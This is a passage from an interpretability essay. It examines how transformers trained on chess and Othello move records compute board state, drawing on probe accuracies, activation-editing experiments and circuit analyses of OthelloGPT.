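Toshniwal and colleagues chose source-target notation for another reason. They test a model by giving it the start of a move and checking whether it completes the move legally. In standard notation, a prompt ending in B could refer to either of a player's bishops, whereas in source-target notation a prompt ending in f1 specifies the bishop on that square.

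They also tested a notation that gives the piece type as well as both squares, so that g1f3 becomes Ng1f3. With this notation, a model can compute the board in few dependent steps, because it doesn't have to trace a piece back through its earlier moves to find its type. In another version, they added the type to only a fraction of the training moves and left it out of the test games. The table gives the percentage of cases, after 51 to 100 plies, in which a 12-layer transformer predicted a legal destination for the piece that moved next.

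| Training games | Squares only | Types on some training moves | Types on all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 98.2 |

With 200,000 training games, the last column is only half a percentage point ahead of the first. The gap would have stayed large if a 12-layer network couldn't trace pieces at this length. Piece types seem mainly to help the network learn a method, since they improved results on small training sets even when the test games lacked them (middle column). They also help directly. When Toshniwal and colleagues asked for the location of a piece of a given type, models trained on 15,000 games were right 99.2 per cent of the time with types in the test games and 91.3 per cent without. This gap also disappeared with 200,000 training games.

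Tracing also requires access to old moves, because a piece may have stood still for most of the game. Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. This reduced the share of legal predictions from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent with 50,000 training games, but only from 97.7 to 95.8 per cent with 200,000. However, the limited model's results with 200,000 games match those of a different design in every digit, so one set may be a copying error. Information can still travel further than 50 tokens by passing through several layers, but this uses up depth. The drop is consistent with tracing, though any other method that relies on old moves would also do worse.

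### Occupied squares and colours in Othello

In Othello, the list of moves shows which squares are occupied, so only the colours can need a long chain of steps. A disc belongs to the player who last placed or flipped it, which resembles the rule of the last arrival in chess. But an Othello record gives only the square of the new disc and leaves out the discs it flips. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the game as highly volatile because one move can recolour a large part of the board.

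In *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of models trained on variants of Othello, the update rule depends on the current board as well as the move. Finding the last move that flipped a disc therefore requires the colours of other discs at the time of each candidate move, and those colours depend on earlier flips.

The opening D3, C3, C4 shows this dependence in three moves. White starts on D4 and E5, and Black on D5 and E4.

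1. Black plays D3, which encloses D4 between D3 and D5. D4 turns black.
2. White plays C3, which encloses D4 between C3 and E5. D4 turns white.
3. Black plays C4, which encloses D4 between C4 and E4. D4 turns black again.

Each flip depends on the one before. If D4 had still been white after Black's first move, White's C3 would have enclosed nothing. If D4 had still been black after C3, Black's C4 would have enclosed nothing either. Such runs also occur in expert play. In the game that Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, gives as an example of perfect play, D4 changes colour on the third, fourth and fifth moves. (Kenneth Li and colleagues label the board as a mirror image in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the paper that introduced OthelloGPT, so there the opening would be E3, F3, F4.)

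However, a network may not need to follow every link, because it can rely on the moves being legal. A legal move must flip at least one disc. When Black plays C4, only one line from that square passes through at least two discs, D4 and E4, so the move must have flipped D4, whatever happened earlier. The same argument shows which discs D3 and C3 flipped. If every move was legal, the last move and the set of occupied squares are therefore enough to work out the colour of D4.

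This doesn't always work. In the opening D3 E3 F3, two lines from F3 each contain at least two discs: E3 and D3 along the row, and E4 and D5 along a diagonal. Since F3 was legal, Black must have flipped at least one disc, but legality alone doesn't show whether E4 was among them. E4 flipped because White's previous move, E3, had turned it white. As the board fills up, more lines contain several discs, so legality alone probably settles fewer cases.

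In chess, the source square of each move gives the next link in the chain, so a network can set up all the links at once and then double them. In Othello the network has to work out the links themselves, and a single flip can depend on several discs, each with its own history. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that even one flip requires information about at least three squares in a line. The number of flips is still limited. D4 shares a row, column or diagonal with 27 other squares, three of which are occupied at the start, so at most 24 moves can flip it. A disc on an edge can change colour only when a player moves on the same edge, and a disc in a corner can never change.

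Missed turns add another dependence. Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that OthelloGPT's input doesn't mark them. Whether a player had to miss a turn depends on the board, so a model may need to compute the colours of earlier discs to determine who placed a later one.

### Why mine/yours coding does not remove the dependence

In the opening D3, C3, C4, each move flips the disc on D4, so its label under mine/yours coding stays the same. The disc on E5 stays white throughout, so its label changes after every move.

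| After | Player to move | D4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Black | white, yours | white, yours |
| D3 | White | black, yours | white, mine |
| C3 | Black | white, yours | white, yours |
| C4 | White | black, yours | white, mine |

When the players alternate, a disc labeled "mine" or "yours" keeps its label if the latest move flipped it and changes its label otherwise. A model still has to know which discs the move flipped. The coding may make the answer easier to store or to read with a linear probe, but it can't remove a chain of dependent flips, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert these labels to black and white.

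Garg measured how much of the board a classifier can predict without working out any flips. The classifier's inputs for each square were whether a player had placed a disc there, which player and how long ago. In random games, it was right about 80 per cent of the time for black/white labels and 81 per cent for mine/yours, but these figures include empty squares, which are easy to predict. On occupied squares alone, the scores were 64 and 65 per cent. Flips therefore matter about equally in both codings, and a classifier that ignores them gets the colour of roughly one disc in three wrong. Garg notes that a classifier with rough rules for flips would do better, so not all of the remaining third requires an exact replay.

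### Whether Othello has a general shortcut

Theorems about inputs of growing length can apply to Othello only if the board grows too. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, describes Othello on an *n* × *n* board, where a game has at most *n*² − 4 moves. It cites a proof by Iwata and Kasai that deciding which player can win from a given position is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in *n*.

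That proof concerns choosing good moves. Replaying a game is much easier. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a deterministic simulation on a finite board is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, if it has polynomially many moves and each takes polynomial time. Replaying Othello meets these conditions. But P includes both problems that shallow circuits can solve and problems that seem to require long chains of steps, and no published result appears to show where in P replaying Othello falls.

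There are reasons both to expect and to doubt that replaying Othello has a general shortcut. A move flips a line only if every disc in it has the right colour, which resembles an AND gate. If legal moves could connect such gates into any circuit, replaying Othello would be as hard as any problem in P, and most theorists would then expect no general shortcut. But each square receives only one disc, and every move must flip something. These restrictions might prevent such a construction, or allow shortcuts like the argument from legality.

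### Where errors should gather

If a network has too few steps to follow these chains, its errors should be concentrated where the chains are longest. In chess games written in source-target notation, it should get piece types wrong more often than piece colours or which squares are empty. Most errors should involve pieces that have moved many times through squares that other types of piece have also used.

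The way errors increase with the number of moves a piece has made could also indicate the method. With five layers available for tracking and one look-up per layer, a network that follows one link at a time would start to fail on pieces that have moved more than five times. A network that doubles the number of links covered at each layer could handle 32 moves. A collection of heuristics would more likely lose accuracy gradually. In standard notation, the network should often make a different mistake and track a piece as still being on a square it has left, especially when a player has two pieces of the same type.

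In Othello, the network should rarely confuse empty and occupied squares, and most errors should involve discs that have flipped often. Errors should be more common near the centre than on the edges, and least common in the corners. Cao and colleagues' categories of illegal moves could help test these predictions. A move to an occupied square suggests a mistake about occupancy, while a move to an empty square that encloses no discs suggests a mistake about colour.

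A good test of these predictions would compare discs that have flipped many times with discs in the same position that have never flipped, rather than late positions with early ones. In chess, it would compare pieces on the same board that have made different numbers of moves.

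## What probes read at each layer, and what their accuracy hides

Researchers can fit a separate probe to the residual stream after each layer to measure how much of the board is readable there. In OthelloGPT, a probe reads about nine squares in ten correctly after one layer, and each of the next five layers removes a little under half of the remaining errors. But most published figures are averages over squares and moves, and a probe that averages 99 per cent can still get at least one square wrong on half of all boards.

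### What an untrained network scores

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues fitted the first probes to OthelloGPT. They labelled the discs black or white and compared a linear probe with a non-linear one, a small neural network with one hidden layer. As a baseline, they fitted both to a network of the same design with random weights. They also trained an eight-layer model on about 112,000 championship games. The table gives the percentage of squares read correctly.

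| Probe | Model's training games | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | 20 million random games | 88.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Non-linear | Championship games | 87.2 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Non-linear | None (random weights) | 74.5 | 74.2 | 73.8 |
| Linear | 20 million random games | 78.1 | 79.4 | 77.8 |
| Linear | None (random weights) | 73.3 | 72.0 | 71.3 |

An untrained network scores over 70 per cent because occupied squares are easy to find. Even random weights pass on some information about which moves appear in the record. Over the first 59 moves of a full game, an average of 34 squares are occupied and 30 are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would get, on average, 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right, or 73 per cent. The untrained network scores about the same, so only accuracy above this level is good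 evidence that a model has worked out colours.

The two trained models have the same depth, yet probe accuracy for the one trained on championship games never exceeds 90.6 per cent. The difference must come from the training data, as the championship games were far fewer and of a different kind. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a model has too few layers.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorised games by training another copy on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible first moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. On games it had never seen, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original. This rules out the explanation that the model recalls complete games. But it is a weak test of whether the method fails on unusual games, because the four first moves are mirror images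 or rotations of one another, and the games that follow are equally long and equally random.

The linear probe failed because its labels were black and white. The model codes discs as mine or yours, so the direction that indicates black on one move indicates white on the next, and no fixed weighted sum of the activations can give a disc's colour on every move. Nanda suggests that the non-linear probe succeeded by combining two simpler facts, which colour is to move and whose disc is on the square.

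### How the errors shrink from layer to layer

Linear probes trained with mine/yours labels are more accurate than the earlier non-linear probes trained with black/white labels. Nanda and colleagues tested their linear probes on 1,000 new games. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer model on random games and got almost the same results.

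| After layer | Nanda and colleagues (% of squares) | Hazineh and colleagues (% of squares) | Wrong squares per board (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.3 |

Nanda and colleagues number these results from 0, so the 99 per cent they report for layer 4 belongs to the fifth layer. Their first value must come from after the first layer, because a probe on the vector before any layer has run distinguishes empty from occupied squares only 76.8 per cent of the time.

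From layer 1 to layer 6, each layer multiplies the error rate by about 0.56. If this had continued, the error after layer 8 would have been about 0.16 per cent, but it stops falling at around 0.5 per cent. Perhaps the last layers mainly choose moves, or perhaps the model's method can't correct the remaining errors. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

The discs that the latest move flipped also become readable gradually. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would usually be right. Nanda and colleagues therefore report an F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the flipped discs and wrongly flags few others. The score rises from 75 per cent after the first layer to 92 after the third and 97 after the sixth. The flips and the board become more accurate together, so the model doesn't establish the flips exactly before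 it works out the board.

The untrained baseline in this study is hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37 per cent accuracy for a network with random weights, about the same as choosing among the three labels at random. But answering "empty" every time would score about 47 per cent, and Li and colleagues' untrained network scored over 70, so the low figure probably reflects a different procedure. Nanda and colleagues also tried guessing the most common content for each square at each move, a more useful comparison, which is right 61.8 per cent of the time. Garg's classifier, which used who had placed each disc and when but ignored flips, reached 81 per cent.

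### How much one layer can work out

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models, down to a single layer with one attention head. The smallest predicted legal moves 94.9 per cent of the time, and their best model 99.9 per cent. A probe on the first layer did about equally well whether the model had one, four or eight layers, so the first layer's probe accuracy of 91 per cent doesn't depend on later layers.

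The first-layer probe's score of nine squares in ten includes the empty squares. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, before its MLP had run. Most of the first-layer probe's mistakes must therefore be about colour. Even if all 5.9 wrong squares on an average board were occupied, the probe would still have the right colour for 28 of the 34 discs, or 83 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for Garg's classifier on occupied squares.

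So one layer already accounts for many flips. It must have computed the colours directly from the list of moves, since the first layer's attention can fetch only the moves and their places in that list, not an earlier board. In the opening D3, C3, C4, for example, the occupied squares and the last move are enough to show that D4 is black.

### What the candidate answers predict

The model cannot be replaying the game one move per layer, because a probe on a single layer can read boards throughout a game. It also seems unlikely that the model merges moves in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, with each layer completing one round. Layer 4 would then have finished boards for only the first 16 moves, layer 5 for the first 32 and layer 6 for the rest, so most boards would become readable in layers 5 and 6. Instead, the largest gain in probe accuracy comes in layer 1. A looser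 version of this method is still possible, since a probe might read a good deal from a half-finished summary of recent moves.

If the model used many heuristics in parallel, accuracy would be high from the first layer, then rise by smaller and smaller amounts, with some errors left at the end. This explanation fits the figures best, but a shortcut that settles each square separately could produce the same curve. Layer 1 might get every disc with a short history of flips exactly right, and each later layer might handle longer histories. If long histories are rarer, accuracy would again rise quickly at first and then slowly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to group discs by their number of flips and plot each group's accuracy by layer. With the shortcut, each group would jump to nearly 100 per cent at its own layer, whereas with heuristics all the groups would improve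 gradually.

If the model succeeds only on ordinary games, average accuracy will still look good as long as the test games resemble the training games, as they do in all these Othello figures. This idea doesn't predict any particular curve.

### Chess models with eight and sixteen layers

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models with eight and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models received the games in standard notation, one character at a time. A linear probe classified the contents of each square into 13 categories, using mine/yours labels. On 10,000 new games, it classified 99.1 per cent of squares correctly in the eight-layer model and 99.6 per cent in the 16-layer model. Probes on untrained networks scored about 75 per cent, since much of a chessboard is predictable without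 following the game.

Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller model and reached a similar level only at layer 12 in the larger one. Karvonen had expected a model to work out the board as early as possible and then use it, but the larger model spread the work over twice as many layers. We therefore can't use the layer at which a board becomes readable to infer how many dependent steps the game requires. In the smaller model, six layers were enough for 99.1 per cent of squares in ordinary games, but the minimum could be lower.

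Standard notation names the type of piece that moves, so working out which square it left should be harder. Karvonen's results by piece type are only weak evidence for this. In the eight-layer model, the opponent's rooks had the lowest F1 score, 0.973. A player has two rooks, and castling moves one of them without naming its square, so a model could easily still represent a rook on its old square. But this doesn't explain why the opponent's king scored lowest in the 16-layer model, and Karvonen doesn't report which wrong answers the probe gave.

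Karvonen also started games with 20 random moves and measured how well the models then played. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, the 16-layer model's win rate fell from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent. The model could have lost track of the board, or it could have been imitating weak players, who also make strange moves. A probe for the players' strength classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as the work of weak players, which fits the second explanation. Karvonen then took the average difference between the model's activations on strong and weak players' games and added it to the model's activations, and the win rate rose to 43.2 per cent. At least part of the drop therefore came from imitation. Karvonen doesn't report the board probe's accuracy on these games, so they don't show how well the model still tracked the board.

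### A shared code for the squares

An ordinary linear probe for Othello uses 192 weighted sums, and nothing connects those for one square with those for another. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee and colleagues asked whether OthelloGPT's code for the board is really such a loose collection. Their probe learns one list of numbers **r** for each square and one list **f** for each possible content (empty, mine or yours). It converts the residual stream into a table **B** and calculates the score for content *c* on square *s* as

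**r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀

This probe uses the same three lists of numbers for the contents of every square, and the same 64 lists for the squares whatever they contain. With 52 numbers in each square's list and two in each content's, it reads 99 per cent of squares correctly at layer 7. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe to about the same size by a standard method, its accuracy fell to 85 per cent, so the squares share more structure than general redundancy would explain.

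The lists for the squares also reflect the board's layout, which the model never saw. About 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar lists are neighbours on the board. Differences in row and column account for 54 per cent of the variation in how similar two lists are. Some of this pattern could arise just because neighbouring squares often have related contents in real games. To check, Lee and colleagues fitted the same probe to real boards written in a random code, and the figure was 24 per cent.

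A code that reflects the layout could help the model apply similar rules along different lines of squares. But Lee and colleagues say they don't claim the model itself computes with these lists, and it could have a shared code whether it uses an exact shortcut or a set of heuristics.

### From correct squares to correct boards

A probe gets a whole board right only if it gets all 64 squares right. If errors were independent, it would do this for a fraction *p*⁶⁴ of boards, where *p* is its accuracy per square. An accuracy of 99 per cent per square would then give about 53 per cent of boards fully correct, and 99.9 per cent would give about 94 per cent.

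For the eight-layer model of Hazineh and colleagues, the same calculation gives 0.2 per cent of boards after layer 1, 33 per cent after layer 4 and 73 per cent after layer 6. For Karvonen's chess models it gives 56 and 77 per cent. A difference of half a percentage point in accuracy per square corresponds to about 20 percentage points in accuracy per board.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A model that gets one move wrong in Othello may get a whole line of discs wrong, which puts several errors on the same board and leaves more of the other boards intact. At 99 per cent accuracy per square, there are 0.64 errors per board on average. The share of boards that are exactly right could then be anywhere from 36 per cent, if no board had more than one error, to nearly 99 per cent, if all the errors fell on a few completely wrong boards.

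Overall accuracy can also hide when in the game errors occur and which discs they affect. If a model with an overall accuracy of 99.5 per cent made all its errors in the last third of a game, its accuracy there would be 98.5 per cent. Assuming independent errors, only about 38 per cent of boards in that third would be entirely correct. Similarly, if one square in 20 held a disc that had been flipped many times and all the errors fell on those discs, the model would get one in ten of them wrong.

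Nanda and colleagues did check whole boards. For each move number, they looked for the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right. Late in the game, they found a growing share of positions in which it didn't at any layer. They show this in a chart but give no overall percentage. They count a board as correct if the probe gets every square right at any layer, so the share of correct boards at a single layer may be lower but can't be higher. Nanda's original probe avoided the problem with late positions because he trained and scored it without the first and last five moves of each game.

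Some of the late errors may come from the labels. Nanda and colleagues call black discs "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. After a player misses a turn, this rule mislabels every disc for the player who is actually to move. A model with a perfect board could then appear to get almost every colour wrong. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* instead labels discs according to the player who is actually to move. Baldwin trained a copy of the model on five million games and found more than 97 per cent of squares correct in layers 5 to 8, peaking at layer 6. He doesn't report how many boards were exactly right.

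None of these studies reports accuracy by how often a disc has flipped. Li and colleagues come closest, charting accuracy against how long a square has been in its current state. Their non-linear probes did best on squares that had changed some time ago, and worse on those changed very recently or very long ago. They interpret this as delay and forgetting. But the time since the last change is a poor guide to the number of dependent steps, since a disc that flipped on the latest move may have flipped once before or ten times.

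### Whether the model uses the board

A linear probe shows that information is present in a form the next layer could extract with a weighted sum. It can't show how the model computed that information, including whether it updated a board move by move. A probe would score equally well on a network that replayed the game and on one that computed each square separately, if both arrived at the same board. The model might also never use the information the probe reads.

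Li and colleagues answered this last objection by editing the board inside the model. They adjusted the vector at the latest move until their probe read a different colour for one disc, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They then counted the illegal moves that the model predicted and the legal moves that it missed, judged by the edited board. When the edits started at layer 4, the model made 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without edits. On boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have learned the legal moves for such boards from its training games, so its later layers must be working them out from the edited board.

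Nanda and colleagues achieved the same by adding the probe's own direction to the residual stream. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and removing a disc left 0.02. In chess, Karvonen deleted a piece that the model was about to move. Without the edit, only about 41 per cent of the model's moves were legal on the new board, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 90.4 per cent of moves were legal for the eight-layer model and 92.0 per cent for the larger one. But deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

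A probe may be able to read the board at a layer where the model doesn't use it. When Hazineh and colleagues edited a single layer, the edit worked best about halfway through the model and had almost no effect in the last two layers, where the probe is close to its most accurate. In their one-layer model, edits to the board failed altogether. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, suggest that such a model may succeed by memorisation, without relying on the board. They also point out that the probe can be applied only after the model's single layer. No later layer could use an edited board, so the failure doesn't settle whether the model used the board earlier.

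Baldwin's edits suggest roughly when the model builds the board. He replaced the entire vector at one layer with a vector calculated from a different game's board. This worked best after layers 4 and 5. When he replaced the vector earlier, later layers mostly restored the real game's board, presumably because their attention heads were still bringing in information about the real moves.

In another experiment, Baldwin reversed the direction that indicates whose turn it is. After an edit at layer 1, the next few layers gradually rebuilt the board from the other player's side and got some discs wrong. The model was evidently still computing the discs' colours in those layers, since it would only have had to exchange "mine" and "yours" if the board had already been complete.

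These experiments show that later layers use the board at the current move, but not how much that board depends on the boards computed at earlier moves, because Li et al. and Lee et al. edited only the latest position in the move list. Changing the partly computed board at move 29 and then reading the board at move 30 would test whether the model passes intermediate results from one move to the next.

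## How OthelloGPT builds the board: evidence from its circuits

Researchers have traced parts of OthelloGPT's computation back from its finished representation of the board to the attention heads and neurons that produce it. They call such a chain of components a circuit. They have found nearly the whole circuit for tracking which squares are occupied. For the colours of the discs, they have worked out one rule in detail and roughly how attention carries colours forward, but an attempt to explain how the model computes flips failed.

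The tracing works because every component adds its output to the residual stream and a probe's reading is a weighted sum of that stream, so the reading splits into a contribution from each component. The smallest component is a neuron, one of 2,048 units in each layer's MLP. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector. If the result is high enough, the neuron fires, which means it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the stream. Layer numbers run from 0 to 7, so neuron L1N421 is in the second layer.

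### How the model finds occupied squares

Nearly all of the computation that distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones happens in the first layer. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) outline the circuit in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, and a companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces it step by step.

The model handles the latest move differently from earlier ones. The vector that encodes each move identifies the square, and this alone pushes the probe's reading for that square towards "occupied". The first layer's MLP adds a second push, with one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares that fires only when a player takes that square. To find these neurons, the note's author looked in one game for the neuron with the largest effect on each newly filled square, then checked by hand that the same neurons responded to the same squares in 20 other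 games. These neurons seem redundant, since the information is already in the stream. The note suggests that the network may have spare capacity.

For earlier moves, the first layer's attention heads bring in the same signal from those moves' positions in the game record. One head fetches the move before the latest, and another the move before that. Other heads attend to all moves an odd number of steps back or all moves an even number of steps back, so together they can cover the whole game. The note confirmed this path in detail only for the two nearest moves and leaves the general case as a conjecture. If the conjecture holds, the model uses a true shortcut, with a single layer replacing up to 60 sequential updates.

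### A rule for one line of squares

The best-understood part of the colour computation involves A4, B4, C4 and D4, which form a straight line from the edge of the board to the centre. A second companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a rule the model applies to these squares. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The player who took A4 is the opponent of the player about to move, so "yours" is the right label for any discs that A4 enclosed. The rule doesn't need to check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty.

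The rule came from a search for a square whose reading changed between layers. At the sixth move of one game, the probe rated "mine" and "yours" about equally likely for C4 after the first layer, and correctly gave "yours" after the second. Most of the change came from the second layer's MLP, and 37 per cent of it from one neuron, L1N421. About 60 per cent of that neuron's activation came from the signal that A4 had just been played. The rule therefore explains 20 to 25 per cent of this one change in C4's reading. Two other neurons that push squares in the same line towards "yours" supply another 30 per cent of the MLP's contribution.

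The check that B4 is occupied works by a double negative:

1. If B4 appears earlier in the record, three attention heads in the first layer bring a signal from that position to the position of A4.
2. This signal silences another first-layer neuron, L0N377, which would otherwise fire when a player takes A4.
3. With L0N377 silent, L1N421 fires in the second layer. If B4 is still empty, L0N377 fires instead, and its effect outweighs the signal from A4, so L1N421 stays silent.

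The note tested this on 50 games. L0N377 fired in exactly the five games in which A4 came before B4, and L1N421 fired in all but the six games in which B4 or C4 was still empty. The note doesn't trace how the model checks C4.

The rule uses only the latest move and the list of earlier moves, so it does not depend on a finished board. The first two layers can access both inputs at every position.

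The rule can be wrong because a legal move at A4 might enclose discs on any of the five lines that run from it, not only the one through B4 and C4. B4 and C4 were both occupied in 44 of the 50 games. In 37 of these, both discs belonged to the player who had taken A4. In the other seven, at least one belonged to the opponent, but L1N421 still fired and pushed the reading the wrong way.

Later layers repaired all of these errors, which affected nine discs in the seven games. The note counts a disc as settled when the probe gives one colour a probability above 0.8. One disc settled on the right colour after the second layer, five after the fourth and three after the fifth. The number of layers needed did not grow with the length of the game. The correction took four layers at the 58th move of one game and five at the 26th move of another. Seven games are too few to establish a pattern, but these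 cases give no sign that corrections run out of layers late in a game.

### The case for a bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues conjecture that the learned algorithm is "just a bag of independent heuristics", which computes the whole board by adding up many rules like this one. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is usually right, and other rules outweigh its errors.

For wider evidence, they followed single squares across many moves in many games and plotted how likely the probe rated each square to be "yours" after each layer. The readings often rose in one layer and fell in the next, mainly in the first five layers, and mostly settled around the sixth. Conflicting rules would produce this kind of movement, whereas a procedure that worked out each disc once would not change its reading afterwards. They caution that some of the movement may arise because earlier layers encode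 the board slightly differently, since they trained the probe on the output of the seventh layer and applied it to all the others.

Some neurons also respond mainly to how many moves have been played, whatever the moves were. This could help the model estimate which moves are likely to be legal, since corners and edges are rarely playable early in a game. The A4 rule does not reappear in shifted form elsewhere on the board, though one would expect it to if the model had a general procedure for lines.

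The evidence covers the step from the board to the legal moves much better. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a move legal, and find that 75.2 per cent of them match a neuron in the fifth to seventh layers with an F1 score above 0.99. Counting along the board's lines gives 1,036 only if we include 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. Without them, the share would be about 81 per cent.

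This last result weakens the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. A complete list of patterns is an exact definition of a legal move, and a set of neurons that covered the whole list would compute legality without error. There is less evidence for colours. The A4 rule accounts for a quarter of one change at one square, in a network with more than 16,000 MLP neurons, and the authors infer the rest. They say they can't rule out a single succinct algorithm working alongside the rules. They add that the network may be too large for its task, which would let it memorise rules where a smaller network would need something more general.

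### Copying a disc's previous colour

The A4 rule deals with discs that the latest move may have flipped, but most discs keep their colour on any given move. Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) proposes that attention heads copy those colours from earlier positions in the move record.

Hazineh and colleagues had already noticed heads that attend only to one player's moves. Maar found that most heads are of this type, some attending to one player's moves and some to the other's. Their attention barely depends on the game: across 200 games, the weight a head gave to a position had an average variance of only 0.0007. Most heads also give less weight to older moves. Such a head takes a nearly fixed blend of one player's moves, rather than picking out the move that last flipped a disc. The information stored at those positions changes from game to game.

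Sorting the moves by player makes the labels easy to convert. The label of an unflipped disc alternates from move to move, so a head that reads only one player's positions can convert everything it collects in the same way. Flips are even easier to handle, because a disc flipped on a given move then belongs to the player who made that move. Maar found that, among the signals the heads write into the stream, the one indicating that a disc had flipped had the largest effect on the colour.

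Maar illustrates the process with the disc on D3 in the second layer, at position 19 of one game. Before attention, the residual stream represented D3 as "yours". A move at position 16 had flipped the disc, and the first layer had recorded the flip at that position. The second layer's attention gave position 16 the most weight and changed the representation to "mine", the correct colour before the latest move. The latest move flipped the disc again, and a neuron in the second layer's MLP, L1N1411, detected this and changed the representation back to "yours".

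A person would update a board by copying each square's old colour and then applying the latest move. A transformer can't do this with finished boards, but each layer of OthelloGPT works from the rough boards of the layer below. Copying from the previous position alone would also copy its mistakes. In Maar's example, the first layer had D3 wrong at position 18, but the flip recorded at position 16 outweighed the error. Blending information from the last ten or so moves lets correct readings outweigh wrong ones, which could explain how a few rounds of revision produce an accurate board.

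This fits Maar's chart of probe accuracy by layer and move number, which leaves out empty squares. In every layer, accuracy is very high up to some move and then begins to drop. Measuring how much the accurate stretch grows from layer to layer would help identify the method, since merging moves in pairs would double it each time and revision by copying would extend it less regularly.

To measure how much of the attention layers' work this account captures, Maar reduced the residual stream to the flipped, mine and yours directions and the average vector. Over 64,000 games, the colours the probe then read from the attention output matched those from the full model for 81.8 per cent of occupied squares. With the flipped direction alone, agreement was 76.8 per cent. With all the directions, it reached 97 per cent for some combinations of layer, move number and region of the board. Guessing between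 two colours would give about 50 per cent, so the account captures a good deal, but it leaves almost one in five occupied squares unexplained. Maar calls it a rough approximation and accidentally left out the direction for newly placed discs, so adding that direction might improve the agreement.

Nearly fixed attention has a weakness that the studies do not explore. A head that separates the players by counting odd and even steps would mix up the moves made before a missed turn, because the record doesn't mark missed turns. If the heads can't compensate, errors in colour should be more common after missed turns.

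Maar also found that the last MLP can work without most of the residual stream it normally receives. When Maar reduced its input to the outputs of the first layer and the last attention layer, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.061 per cent of cases, compared with 0.007 per cent for the intact model. The last attention layer reads the results of the first seven layers at every position, including the current one, and evidently gathers most of the information required for the final step.

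### A theory of flips that failed its test

If attention supplies the old colours, the MLPs should compute which discs the latest move flips. Maar expected to find individual neurons for this, and L1N1411 looked like a good example. Based on its weights, it appears to fire when a player takes F5, G6 or H7 and encloses a diagonal line of discs that ends at C2.

Maar turned this into a general hypothesis. Each rule names a disc at the far end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was sufficiently higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had a great many, especially in later layers.

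In the test, Maar worked out which rules applied to each move, kept the neurons that matched them, and replaced the output of every other neuron in the layer with that neuron's average. If the hypothesis were right, the kept neurons would still have flipped the correct discs. They did no better than a layer in which every neuron's output had been replaced, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that most of the layer was left intact. The setup did work for neuron L1N1411, which had suggested the hypothesis.

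Maar considers this only mild evidence against readable neurons and mentions a possible bug, since only one example was checked thoroughly. The test may also have been too strict for the kind of rule Lin and colleagues describe. Maar's rules specify who owns the discs in a line, but the A4 neuron responds only to whether squares are occupied. And if approximate rules correct one another, an experiment that keeps only the neurons whose rules hold will remove many of the corrections.

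Another problem is that a neuron can fire whenever a disc flips without helping to flip it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh and colleagues, ranked neurons by how reliably they fired when the disc on G2 flipped. Only two of the top four wrote "yours" for G2 into the stream, while the others did something else related to that square. Maar's criterion relied on activation alone, so it would have accepted all four.

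### How many neurons follow readable rules

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation by following a series of yes-or-no questions, with at most four per prediction. The questions could be about the content of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move had flipped.

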